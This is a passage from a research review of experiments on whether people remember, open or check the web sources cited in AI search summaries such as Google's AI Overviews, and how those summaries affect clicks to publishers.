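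None of these replications repeated the experiments on saving and erasing, which matter more for source memory. Schooler and Storm (2021) later found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they believe the saving is reliable. So the finding about thinking of Google has failed to replicate, but the finding that people forget what a computer will keep has some later support.

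### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People can also forget that a fact came from outside their own heads, which is a more basic error than confusing two websites.

In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) reported nine experiments on a related illusion. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, the first gave about 200 Americans questions such as "How does a zipper work?" Half looked up the answers online, and half had to do without outside sources. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on six other subjects without the internet, including weather, food and American history, as The Psychologist reported. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although their searches had been on unrelated subjects.

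Other researchers have reproduced this. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the pages made no difference. In the last experiment, some people did not search but saw a list of results with snippets before they read, and they were as confident as those who searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that this preview made the text feel familiar when people read it. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation, reports nine experiments on related questions and concludes that the effect of searching on confidence depends on the cues people have while they search.

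Ward (2021) ran eight experiments with 1,917 people in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. In the basic version, people answered ten general knowledge questions alone or with Google. Those who used Google got more right, but they also became more confident in their own memories. Sanchez (2022) explains in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* that they predicted higher scores on a second test without Google, then did no better on it than those who had answered alone.

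Ward then found that the illusion disappeared when people had to write down their own answer before searching, or when Google's results took 25 seconds to appear. Both changes gave people the chance to notice that they didn't know. With easy questions, Google made no difference to people's confidence.

Only the last experiment tested source memory directly. People answered 50 questions from their own knowledge, with Google or with Wikipedia, and then saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones. For each, they said whether they had answered it from their own knowledge, answered it using the internet, or not seen it before. The Google users were far less accurate than the Wikipedia users, and more often credited themselves with answers they had found online, according to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. Ward's explanation is that the text around the answer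 in a Wikipedia article reminds people they were reading something. That is plausible, but the Wikipedia users also got a direct link to the right page instead of having to search, so the surrounding text was not the only difference between the groups.

### The baseline

The trivia experiments don't show how well people remembered websites. Participants dealt with facts they had no personal reason to want, and Ward asked only whether an answer came from the internet, so people could answer correctly without remembering any site. Estimates have to come from real news reading. A reasonable estimate is that one in three people who clicked through from a search engine could name the outlet within two days, or one in four if the page was an explainer. Even if a summary left these readers with no memory of the cited pages, their recall would fall by only about 24 to 37 percentage points. People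 who typed in a newspaper's address remembered the outlet much more often, but they weren't using search.

Even this baseline applies only to people who opened a page. For people who got their answer from the results page, perhaps from an answer box, the nearest figure is the 22% among search readers who clicked on a story but read no more than a few lines.

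## Do people remember where a claim in an AI answer came from?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people remember the pages cited in an AI summary, either right after reading it or later. In related studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly asked whether people remembered that an AI was involved at all, and scores were low. But in the closest of these studies, people also forgot ordinary websites, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting is due to AI.

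### Remembering that an AI wrote it

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked 101 native German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants first read short descriptions of six websites. Three had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia, but the researchers did not tell participants about this division. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. Statements were paired with sites at random for each participant, so a statement's content gave no clue to where it had appeared. After a filler task, participants took a surprise test with the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they answered "new" or picked one of the six sites.

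Social psychologists devised this method to find out whether people sort speakers by gender or age without being asked to. It relies on people's mistakes. Suppose the statement that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts appeared on ChatGPT's page. Someone who has forgotten the page but remembers that an AI wrote the statement will choose among the three AI sites, and might answer "Gemini". Someone who never noticed that an AI wrote it is as likely to answer "Wikipedia" as "Gemini". People can also answer "Gemini" by chance, so Metzger and colleagues corrected for guessing with a processing tree, which here has an extra branch for people who remember only the kind of site.

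People recognized a statement with probability 0.79. When they did, they remembered the specific site with probability 0.05 if the site was human-written and 0.01 if it was AI-written. When they had forgotten the site, they remembered whether it was human-written or AI-written with probability 0.12 for human-written sites and 0.00 for AI-written sites. They guessed that they had seen 45% of the statements they were unsure about, and they chose AI 51% of the time when they had to guess the kind of site.

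The table shows what these estimates imply for 1,000 statements from each kind of site.

| Route through the tree | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the statement and remembers the site | 8, all right | 40, all right |
| Recognizes it, remembers only the kind of site, guesses among three | 0 | 90, of which 30 right |
| Recognizes it, remembers neither, guesses | 782, of which 133 right | 660, of which 108 right |
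| Doesn't recognize it, guesses "old", guesses the site | 95, of which 16 right | 95, of which 15 right |
| Right answers among statements called old | 157 of 885 (18%) | 193 of 885 (22%) |

Guessing at random among six sites would be right 17% of the time. For the AI sites, all but 8 of the 157 right answers were lucky guesses. The estimates also imply that people attributed 51% of the AI-site statements to an AI site and 56% of the human-site statements to a human site, where chance would give 50%.

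The model pools everyone's answers, so it could miss a few people who remembered a lot. The difference between 0.12 and 0.00 is also uncertain. The standard errors are 0.05 and 0.06, so the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

Metzger and colleagues raise a larger problem, which is that participants remembered the statements well but almost nothing about the specific sites of either kind. They had not told participants to pay attention to the sites, so participants may have ignored them altogether and never registered whether an AI wrote them. Because memory for the human-written sites was already close to zero, memory for the AI sites could hardly be worse, and the experiment can't settle whether AI content harms source memory. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up in the United States with more prominent sources, which would make any difference easier to detect.

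The conditions were also harder than in an ordinary search, because participants faced 84 statements in a row that they had neither chosen nor needed. The British news readers who reached a story through a search engine did much better at naming the outlet, but each had picked that one story, and some read that outlet every day.

The question was about the site that displayed the claim. For the woman who looked up green tea and bleeding gums, that is like remembering that she got the tip from Google's summary. The experiment did not test whether people remember the source cited for a claim, which in her case was a pharmacy chain.

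### A label that most readers missed

People do somewhat better when a single text plainly names its author, though most still miss it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text, written by ChatGPT, about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of the participants, a note directly under the text named ChatGPT as the author and explained that it was an artificial intelligence. Participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend, and were then asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

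Of the 383 people who had the note, 41.5% said yes, as did 6.9% of people who had seen no note. If people in the first group who didn't register the note also said yes at the 6.9% rate, about 37% of the group actually remembered it.

Participants answered within the same survey, after reading texts of fewer than 200 words, so the most likely explanation is that most of them never read the note. König and colleagues treat the answers as a measure of whether people noticed the note, and found that people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice it. The study can't distinguish people who overlooked the note from people who read it and forgot.

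This is a reason to expect people to remember little about where claims in AI summaries came from. The note was a full sentence about the only source, while an AI Overview cites several pages, sometimes only through icons. If most readers can miss that sentence, probably few could list sources shown as icons, though the two situations differ enough that this is only a guess.

### Whose idea was it?

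In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied a different confusion, in which people mix up an AI's ideas with their own. They gave 184 adults in Britain and the United States eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants entered five ideas of a few words for each problem. They had to think of the ideas alone for half of the problems and paste them from a chatbot beside the form for the other half. They then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

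About six days later, participants saw the 40 sentences again, without the original ideas and mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work.

| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
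|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Self | 38% | 79% |
| Self | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%.

People remembered sources best when they had worked without AI and worst when they had combined their own work with the AI's. When the AI had done everything, they remembered who wrote the sentences nearly as well as when they had worked without it. The 38% in the second row is well below chance. When people had written a sentence around the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time.

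Participants seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence. When the idea was theirs, they claimed it 92% of the time if they had also written the sentence, but 64% of the time if the AI had. When the idea was the AI's, they claimed it 62% and 21% of the time, respectively. On average, having written the sentence raised the chance of claiming the idea by 35 percentage points, and having had the idea raised it by 37. The source-monitoring framework would predict this pattern.

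Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a processing tree model to the answers to separate memory from guessing. When people correctly recognized an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to credit themselves with ideas (guessing AI 43% of the time) and the AI with sentences (guessing AI 60% of the time). The researchers attribute this to a bare idea feeling like one's own thought and a smooth sentence feeling like a chatbot's. The model did not reproduce how answers to different items varied together, so the researchers treat these numbers as averages.

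Some of the success with sentences may not come from memory. When asked how they had decided, 58% of participants mentioned style, such as British or American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people in other studies usually spot AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the scores here. That comparison is not quite fair, because those studies used other people's writing, and people presumably recognize their own more easily.

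Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Their estimates at the end of the test were 12% higher than their real scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. For ideas from the AI that they had put into their own words, their confidence in individual answers averaged 80 out of 100, but they were right 38% of the time, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong.

Remembering whether an idea was your own is different from remembering which website a claim came from. Someone deciding whether an idea was her own can search her memory for the effort of thinking it up, but a reader deciding whether a claim came from a pharmacy or a newspaper has no such effort to recall and must rely on what the pages looked like. The first question also has only two possible answers, while a claim could have come from any of many publishers. A person could score perfectly on the test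 by Zindulka and colleagues and still be unable to name any page behind the chatbot's suggestions. The web-search study nearest to theirs is Ward's last experiment, in which Google users often credited themselves with answers they had found online.

Zindulka and colleagues suspect that AI search also leaves weaker memories, because it removes steps, such as moving between websites, that normally give people distinctive things to remember. They did not test this.

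### How much people learn from a summary

In the largest set of experiments on AI summaries, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) studied what people learn from them. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They argue that people learn more deeply when they find and combine sources themselves, which a summary does for them. If so, people should learn less from a summary even when it contains the same facts as the links.

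In the first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden so they could advise an imaginary friend. Hedrih (2026) describes the next two in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. The second gave 1,979 people the same information in response to a single query, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, which comes closest to how people search today, everyone used Google to learn about living more healthily, but some used the ordinary results and others the AI Overview.

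Summary readers spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person. Melumad, in an article republished by ScienceAlert, adds that the advice contained fewer facts. A separate group of people, who didn't know which tool each writer had used, found the advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

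Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with roughly 800 people that included a version of ChatGPT with live web links. Only about one in four clicked any of the links, and people given the linked version still learned less deeply than those who used ordinary search.

These results deserve more weight than those of the smaller studies because they come from more people and were consistent across seven experiments. But they are limited as evidence about memory. People wrote their advice once they had finished reading, so the experiments measured what they had just taken in. Some of the evidence is also people's own impression of how much they learned. Hedrih points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was.

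Neither the paper's abstract nor Hedrih's account mentions a test of memory for sources. Shallow knowledge doesn't imply a forgotten source, since people can give excellent gardening advice without remembering any website they learned it from. People who used the ordinary search results did spend longer on separate pages, so they had more chance to notice who published them. The advice that Melumad and Yun's participants wrote could still provide some evidence if someone counted how often they told the friend where a tip came from. König and colleagues did similar coding when they checked whether the WhatsApp messages in their study mentioned AI as the source. But people often leave out sources they remember, so the count would give only a lower limit on memory.

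*The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, an unpublished master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano (Profeti and Pinzauti, 2026), describes a much smaller study in which 36 people read both short articles and AI-written summaries of them. The summary came before, during or after the article, as either a paragraph or bullet points. Summaries improved scores on multiple-choice questions, mostly when they came before the article, but did not help people recall the article without prompts.

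Bullet points also made people more likely to accept false answers that the researchers had planted among the choices. The odds were almost six times as high, which would raise a 20% acceptance rate to about 60%. Profeti and Pinzauti interpret this as a sign of trouble with source monitoring. They could be right if people confused what they had read with what merely sounded right. But accepting a false answer is an error about content, and a person can make it while knowing exactly which article she read. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because the study had only 36 people spread over several conditions.

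### The missing experiment

A test of memory for cited pages could take most of its design from the studies above. Participants would use a mock search engine to look up a dozen everyday questions, such as how to treat bleeding gums. The answers would contain 24 claims from six publishers, for example two health organizations, two shops and two newspapers. As in the experiment by Metzger and colleagues, the software would pair claims and publishers at random for each person, so that nobody could work out the source from the content. Each claim would therefore have to be one that any of the six might plausibly print.

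One group would get an ordinary list of results and open the pages, each with its own design. A second would get an AI summary with the same claims in the same words, and with links laid out as Google shows them. A third would get that summary without links. Because the third group would never see a publisher, their answers when later asked to choose one would show how well people do by guessing.

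Everyone in the second group would be free to click, and the researcher would have to keep those who clicked in the group when comparing the averages. People who click are probably more curious than the rest, so moving or dropping them would make the groups differ in more than the page they saw. It also makes sense to record how much time people spend, but not to equalize it. People would presumably spend less time on the summary, as they did in Melumad and Yun's experiments, and that is part of how a summary affects memory.

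The memory test has to come as a surprise, because people who expect one will study the site names. A person can be surprised only once, so separate groups would take the test after five minutes, two days and a week. The two-day results could be roughly compared with those of the British news readers, and the one-week results with those of the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study.

Each question should give people more help than the last. They would first see all 24 claims, mixed with new ones, and say which they had seen before and, in their own words, where. Next, for each claim they recognized, they would say whether they had read it in an AI summary, on a web page or somewhere else. They would see the list of six publishers only after that, because it gives away the names. At the end, they could see the publisher's logo or card again, as in Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's test.

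The software would log where people scrolled and which links they hovered over, and some participants could wear eye trackers, to separate people who forgot a source from people who never noticed it. The five-minute test also helps, because if nobody can name a publisher after five minutes, they probably never read its name.

The processing tree that Metzger and colleagues used would suit the analysis if kinds of publisher replaced AI and human sites. It would detect a reader who has forgotten the pharmacy chain's name but remembers that the advice came from a shop. Remembering that much is useful when she decides how far to trust advice about mouthwash.

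The experiment would need about 1,800 people if each gave one answer. This estimate assumes that people who open the pages remember the publisher of 20% of the claims they recognize, that summary readers remember it for 5%, and that everyone guesses evenly among the six publishers when they have forgotten. The first group would then name the right publisher for 33% of the claims and the second for 21%. A researcher would need just under 200 answers from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that gap, and the experiment would test three groups at three delays. Asking each person about many claims would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If the true gap were half as large, the experiment would need roughly four times as many answers.

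If the second group did no better than the third after five minutes, people would have remembered nothing from the links. If it did better after five minutes but not after a week, people would have read the names and then forgotten them. If even the people who opened the pages were only guessing within two days, the summary would have made no lasting difference.

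## How often do people open the pages behind a summary?

In a randomized experiment in early 2026, American desktop users opened an outside website in about 27% of the Google searches that showed them an AI summary. When researchers hid the summary without telling them, users opened one in about 46%. Links inside the summary produced only about 7% of the clicks, or roughly one visit to a cited page for every 40 searches. This experiment is the best evidence so far on the question.

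### Answers without a click

Search engines have answered some questions on the results page for more than a decade. Someone might read the boiling point of ethanol in an answer box and close the tab, while someone else scrolls through ten useless results and gives up. Both appear in click records as zero-click searches, although only the first person found what she wanted. Researchers call that outcome "good abandonment", which Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, defines as getting what one needs from the results page without visiting a website.

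*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* cites studies from 2010 to 2018 that together found that answer boxes and similar features on the results page can lower click rates, hold people's attention and change how credible they find a source. In 2023, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues studied the same features using ordinary users' browsing records, the method that later studies of AI summaries adopted.

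Showing people part of an article does not always reduce visits to its publisher. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews research on news aggregators, which display headlines and snippets from many newspapers. Traffic to other publishers fell when Google News lost its Associated Press stories, and Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News closed in Spain. A headline can make someone want to read the article. An AI summary may do that too, but it may also give readers everything they would have opened the article to find.

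Google searches have ended without a click more often since AI Overviews launched in May 2024. The share of news searches ending this way rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the following year, according to Similarweb, a web analytics firm cited by Columbia Journalism Review. An analysis by the research firm SparkToro, reported by UCLA Anderson Review, found that up to 68% of all US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026. These figures don't show how much of the change AI summaries caused, because people's searches and their use of chatbots also changed over the same period.

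### Pew's browsing records

In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to Google search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They left the browser for at least five seconds after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of the others. The data came from 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing throughout March 2025 and made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew ran the same searches again in April to see which produced a summary, and 18% did.

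The comparison cannot establish that summaries caused the difference, because Google does not show them at random. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word got a summary, compared with 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types "bbc news" wants to visit the BBC's site and will click, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may want only the number and might have left without clicking even if there had been no summary.

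Pew's *Investigating Click Behaviors* addressed part of this problem with a statistical model that accounted for a search's length and grammar, and for differences in how often people click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when there was a summary, though the gap narrowed slightly for longer searches. But the model had no information about what people wanted, so it couldn't distinguish "Tom Hanks age" from "Tom Hanks interview", which are equally long and not phrased as questions, though only the second calls for a website.

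Running the searches again also introduced errors, because a search that produced a summary in April may not have done so in March. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. Pew also collected only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% leaves out clicks on any others. Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

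Pew's click rates look too low. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries made by US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 led to an outside website, about twice Pew's rate even for pages without a summary. One likely reason is that Pew recognized a click only if the next page visited was among the links it collected in April. If someone clicked a result that had since dropped off the first page, Pew would have recorded them as leaving Google for an unrelated site. Pew also counted repeat visits to the same results page separately. Both problems would lower the rates with and without a summary, so the ratio between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate.

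### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, chose at random who would see summaries, which avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of search. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular use of both. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 took part. Agarwal and Sen excluded 19 people who turned out to work for Google rating search results.

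Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks in January and February 2026. A computer assigned participants to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google's pages unchanged. For another 374, the extension deleted each AI summary as the page loaded and moved the results up to fill the space. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search, whenever they searched. Pages took about two seconds to load whether or not the extension was hiding summaries. At the end, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

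The extension also recorded when it hid a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the two groups on the same kind of search. Summaries appeared, or would have appeared, on about 41% of searches. The first two rows of the table come from the June 2026 revision of the paper, as reported by PPC Land. The other two come from the April draft and cover searches for which Google offered no summary. All four rows count clicks on ordinary links, not advertisements.

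| | Control group | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google offers a summary: outside clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Google offers a summary: searches with no outside click | 73% | 54% |
| Google offers no summary: outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google offers no summary: searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

The searches without a summary served as a placebo test. The extension had nothing to hide on those pages, so the two groups should have behaved alike, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. If people in the second group had just been more inclined to click, they would have clicked more on these searches too.

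Showing a summary cut clicks per search by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37. Hiding the summary raised clicks by about two-thirds, a larger percentage because it is measured from the lower figure.

The figures also imply that people who clicked at all opened about the same number of pages with or without a summary, roughly 1.4 per search. So the summaries mostly reduced the number of searches that led to any click. Participants did not search more often to make up for it. Summaries appeared on 41% of searches and reduced clicks by about a quarter of a click on each, so outside websites lost around 10 clicks per 100 searches, or a sixth of the total.

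Almost all of the lost clicks came from searches with the summary at the top of the page, where more than 87% of summaries appeared. In the April draft, hiding a summary in that position raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the summary was further down, people clicked 0.68 times per search with it and 0.69 times without it. Moving summaries down the page might not restore the clicks, though, because Google chose the positions and may put summaries lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

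Summaries reduced clicks by 0.26 per search for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. Agarwal and Sen found no reliable effect on clicks when people searched for a particular website or for something to buy, though they had fewer of these searches to study. In the April draft, summaries reduced clicks by 0.32 per search among people over 37 and by 0.18 among younger people. Websites in the top three positions on the page lost the most clicks.

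After the two weeks, about 60% of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the groups, hiding summaries from people who had seen them and showing them to people who hadn't. Sen told the podcast host Eric Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the results were consistent in both periods, with people clicking more when the summaries were hidden.

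A second randomized experiment had a similar result. Stephanie Wang and colleagues assigned 1,100 Google users to different versions of search and published the results in August 2026. According to Lazuk, removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches leading to an outside click by 8.8 percentage points. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the comparable difference across all searches was 10 points.

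The control group can also be used to estimate how misleading a comparison like Pew's would be. In the April draft, people in that group clicked 0.38 times per search when there was a summary and 0.63 times when there wasn't, or 40% less. In the randomized comparison, clicks fell by 38%. The share of searches without any click differed by 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the randomized one. Pew's method could mislead, as Google said, but the error in this sample would have been small.

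The experiment did not include phones, where hiding part of the page matters more because the screen is smaller. Its participants were also active internet users who take part in studies for money. Both experiments measured Google's page as it was at the time.

### Fewer clicks, but better ones?

Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, has described visits from pages with AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks", PPC Land reports. On this view, summaries mainly remove visits in which someone opens a page, sees a date or a number and leaves.

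Agarwal and Sen tested this by recording whether people used the back button to return to Google after clicking, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. If summaries had removed mostly brief visits, the remaining visits in the control group should have been longer on average. But the two groups did not differ meaningfully on any of these measures.

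Google's claim would predict a large drop in brief visits. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of visits are brief when there are no summaries, or about 19 of the 62 clicks per 100 searches. If summaries removed the brief visits first, the loss of 25 clicks would eliminate nearly all of them. A weaker version of the claim, in which summaries remove slightly more of the poor visits than of the good ones, is harder to rule out. The researchers also note that time on a page is a noisy measure, and they did not record whether visitors bought or subscribed to anything.

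### What websites see

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect using Wikipedia's monthly figures for how many readers reach each article from a search engine. Google made AI Overviews standard for US users in May 2024, but not for users in Germany or France that year. English Wikipedia gets about 40% of its traffic from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers therefore compared search traffic to about half a million English articles with traffic to their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024, and did the same for a similar number of articles with French versions.

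The averages Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report are enough to reproduce their result. In the German comparison, an English article averaged 4,222 visits from search a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterward, a fall of 15.7%. The German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. If English traffic would otherwise have followed German traffic, it should have kept 89.2% of its visits, but it kept 84.3%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, a loss of 5.45%. The same calculation with the French articles gives 4.82%. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. An earlier estimate of about 15%, which Xu and colleagues repeat, is out of date.

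The 5% loss isn't directly comparable to the experiment's 40%, which applies only to searches with a summary. The Wikipedia figure also includes readers who had no summaries in their country, people who used other search engines, and searches for which Google showed no summary. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by 12% to 14%. If summaries reduced visits by 40%, about a third of the searches that lead Americans to Wikipedia would need to have one. That is more than the 18% Pew found for all searches in March 2025, but people who end up on Wikipedia are usually looking for information, and Google is most likely to show summaries for those searches.

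So the Wikipedia estimate is, if anything, rather large, and other causes may have contributed to it. Agarwal and Sen point out that comparing languages cannot rule out other changes that affected English readers in the same months. For instance, Americans may have taken up ChatGPT faster than Germans did.

Website owners can use Search Console, a free Google tool, to check how often people see and click their links in search, but not how many visits a summary prevented. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of those features to find out how many clicks they had been sending. The site's ordinary listings may also have gained some clicks after it opted out.

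That 21% is three times the share for cited links in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it also includes AI Mode, and it is one site's estimate. A site that Google's summaries often cite would get more of its visits from them. Opting out also doesn't bring back the readers who stopped at the summary, since Google can still write one from other pages. Agarwal and Sen raise this problem in an article on their findings, in response to a British proposal to let publishers opt out.

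### Chat assistants send fewer people onward

People open outside pages even less often when a chatbot answers them. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to a page through it, while 10% of Google users had none through Google. The session and query rates are not directly comparable, because a ChatGPT session may contain many questions, and some sessions, such as those asking for a wedding toast, involve no search.

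Chatbots are nonetheless replacing search engines for some tasks. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. In Shi and colleagues' data, chatbot users who clicked through visited reference, academic and technical sites more often than Google users did, and ad-funded sites less often. Shi and colleagues suggest that people will keep visiting websites for needs that only the website can meet, such as examining detailed evidence or using an interactive tool.

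AI Mode seems to fall between the two. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the share of searches leading to a click by 18.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found a way around the extension.

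### What people say and what they do

People's descriptions of their own searching are not a reliable guide to how often they click. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who stopped seeing summaries opened two-thirds more pages on the affected searches, but almost none of them noticed any change. After two weeks, they rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it the same as the control group did.

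Someone who says she "sometimes" checks the sources may still be right. On average, participants in the control group each made about 98 searches in two weeks, and their searches with a summary led to about 16 outside clicks. If 7% of those clicks were on cited links, the average person opened about one cited page in that time. She could fairly call that "sometimes", even though she would have ignored the sources in about 39 of 40 summaries. She may also remember the one visit better than the times she opened nothing.

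Asking people about particular visits is not much more reliable. Among the British news readers who reached a story through a search engine, only 57% remembered doing so when asked within two days.

Laboratory studies can overstate how often people click. When Melumad and Yun gave people a version of ChatGPT with web links and a topic to learn about, about one in four clicked a link during that single task, roughly ten times the rate per search for cited links in the field experiment. People presumably put more effort into learning about a topic for a study than into everyday searches.

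One self-reported trait, comfort with AI tools, did predict how often people clicked. In the April draft, participants who said they were comfortable with these tools clicked about 0.14 fewer times per search than the others when they saw summaries. With the summaries hidden, the two groups clicked almost equally often, so people who are comfortable with AI are more willing to stop at the summary, rather than less curious about websites in general.

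### A click is not a check

The woman who searched for green tea and bleeding gums could click the link to the pharmacy chain's article without checking the claim. Checking it would mean finding the sentence about gum bleeding, comparing it with the summary's wording and considering whether the article gave good grounds for it. A log records only that she opened the page and how long she stayed, so it would look the same whether she spent half a minute on the trial or on the mouthwash offers.

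Even reading the article carefully would show only whether the summary had reported it correctly, not whether the article was right about the trial. Many people click to read more, watch the video or buy the tea, not to verify anything.

People can also check a claim without clicking on a cited link. Someone checking a claim about green tea and gums could read the snippets under the ordinary results, or search again for "green tea gums evidence", which Pew would record as continuing to search Google. She could also hover over a link to see which website it leads to, or ask her dentist. About 93% of the clicks to external sites in Agarwal and Sen's experiment went to links outside the summary, and some of those visitors may have been looking for a second opinion. A second page can be a better test of whether a claim is true than the cited page, provided it didn't get the claim from that page,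 but it can't show whether the summary represented its own source correctly.

For these reasons, one visit to a cited page per 40 searches is not an estimate of how often people check. But it does set an upper limit on how often they compared a summary with the full text of the pages it cites, since that requires opening a page.

### When not clicking makes sense

Opening every cited page would defeat the purpose of a summary. A visit is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort it takes. In a hypothetical case where a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a one-minute visit to the cited page would reveal half of such errors, the visit catches an error one time in 40. It is therefore worthwhile only if acting on the error would cause more than 40 minutes' worth of trouble. By that standard, checking the year a bridge opened before mentioning it to a friend is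 rarely worthwhile.

Health advice can pass the test even when it seems harmless. Rinsing with cooled tea is unlikely to hurt anyone, but bleeding gums can be a sign of gum disease, and someone who relies on tea may put off seeing a dentist. The stakes depend on what the reader would have done otherwise, which the summary can't take into account. The reader also needs some idea of how likely the claim is to be wrong, and a later section covers how well people can judge that.

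The satisfaction ratings fit the idea that most of the extra searches without a click were good abandonment. If summaries had led people to give up without an answer, the control group should have been less satisfied, and it wasn't. Agarwal and Sen draw a less favorable conclusion, that summaries take visits away from publishers without measurably improving search. The ratings support both readings, since people seem to have been about equally happy to read a summary or to open a page. Agarwal told Seufert that the ratings could have missed a small gain in convenience, because people were answering from memory after two weeks. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people who believe a wrong answer will be satisfied too.

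Even when readers sensibly decide not to open the pages behind a summary, publishers can lose advertising and subscription income, and the summaries depend on what those publishers produce. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Google keeps the attention and the advertising income while publishers lose both, and that citations won't make up for the loss because they bring in so few of the clicks.

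A reader who doesn't open the source page loses a chance to learn who made the claim. British data suggest that one in three people who click through from a search can name the outlet up to two days later. At that rate, 100 searches without summaries would result in about 15 people who could name a website they had read, compared with about 9 for 100 searches with summaries. These are rough estimates, because they assume that American searches of every kind work like British news reading. The drop comes entirely from fewer visits, so it would happen even if summaries had no effect on memory.

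## What makes people look at the sources they are shown?

A reader has to see the link to a cited page before she can remember the page. She may then hover over the link to see which site it leads to, or open the page and read some of it. Researchers have found that the layout of the links strongly affects how often people hover over them and open the pages. But no published study appears to have tested whether any layout helps people remember the sources later.

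### Seeing the links

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded where 36 people in Melbourne looked on imitation Google results pages. For each of ten tasks, they read a short scenario, such as wondering how much the average American gives to charity, and clicked a link that ran a ready-made search. An AI summary appeared above ten ordinary results. People could open the results and take as long as they liked.

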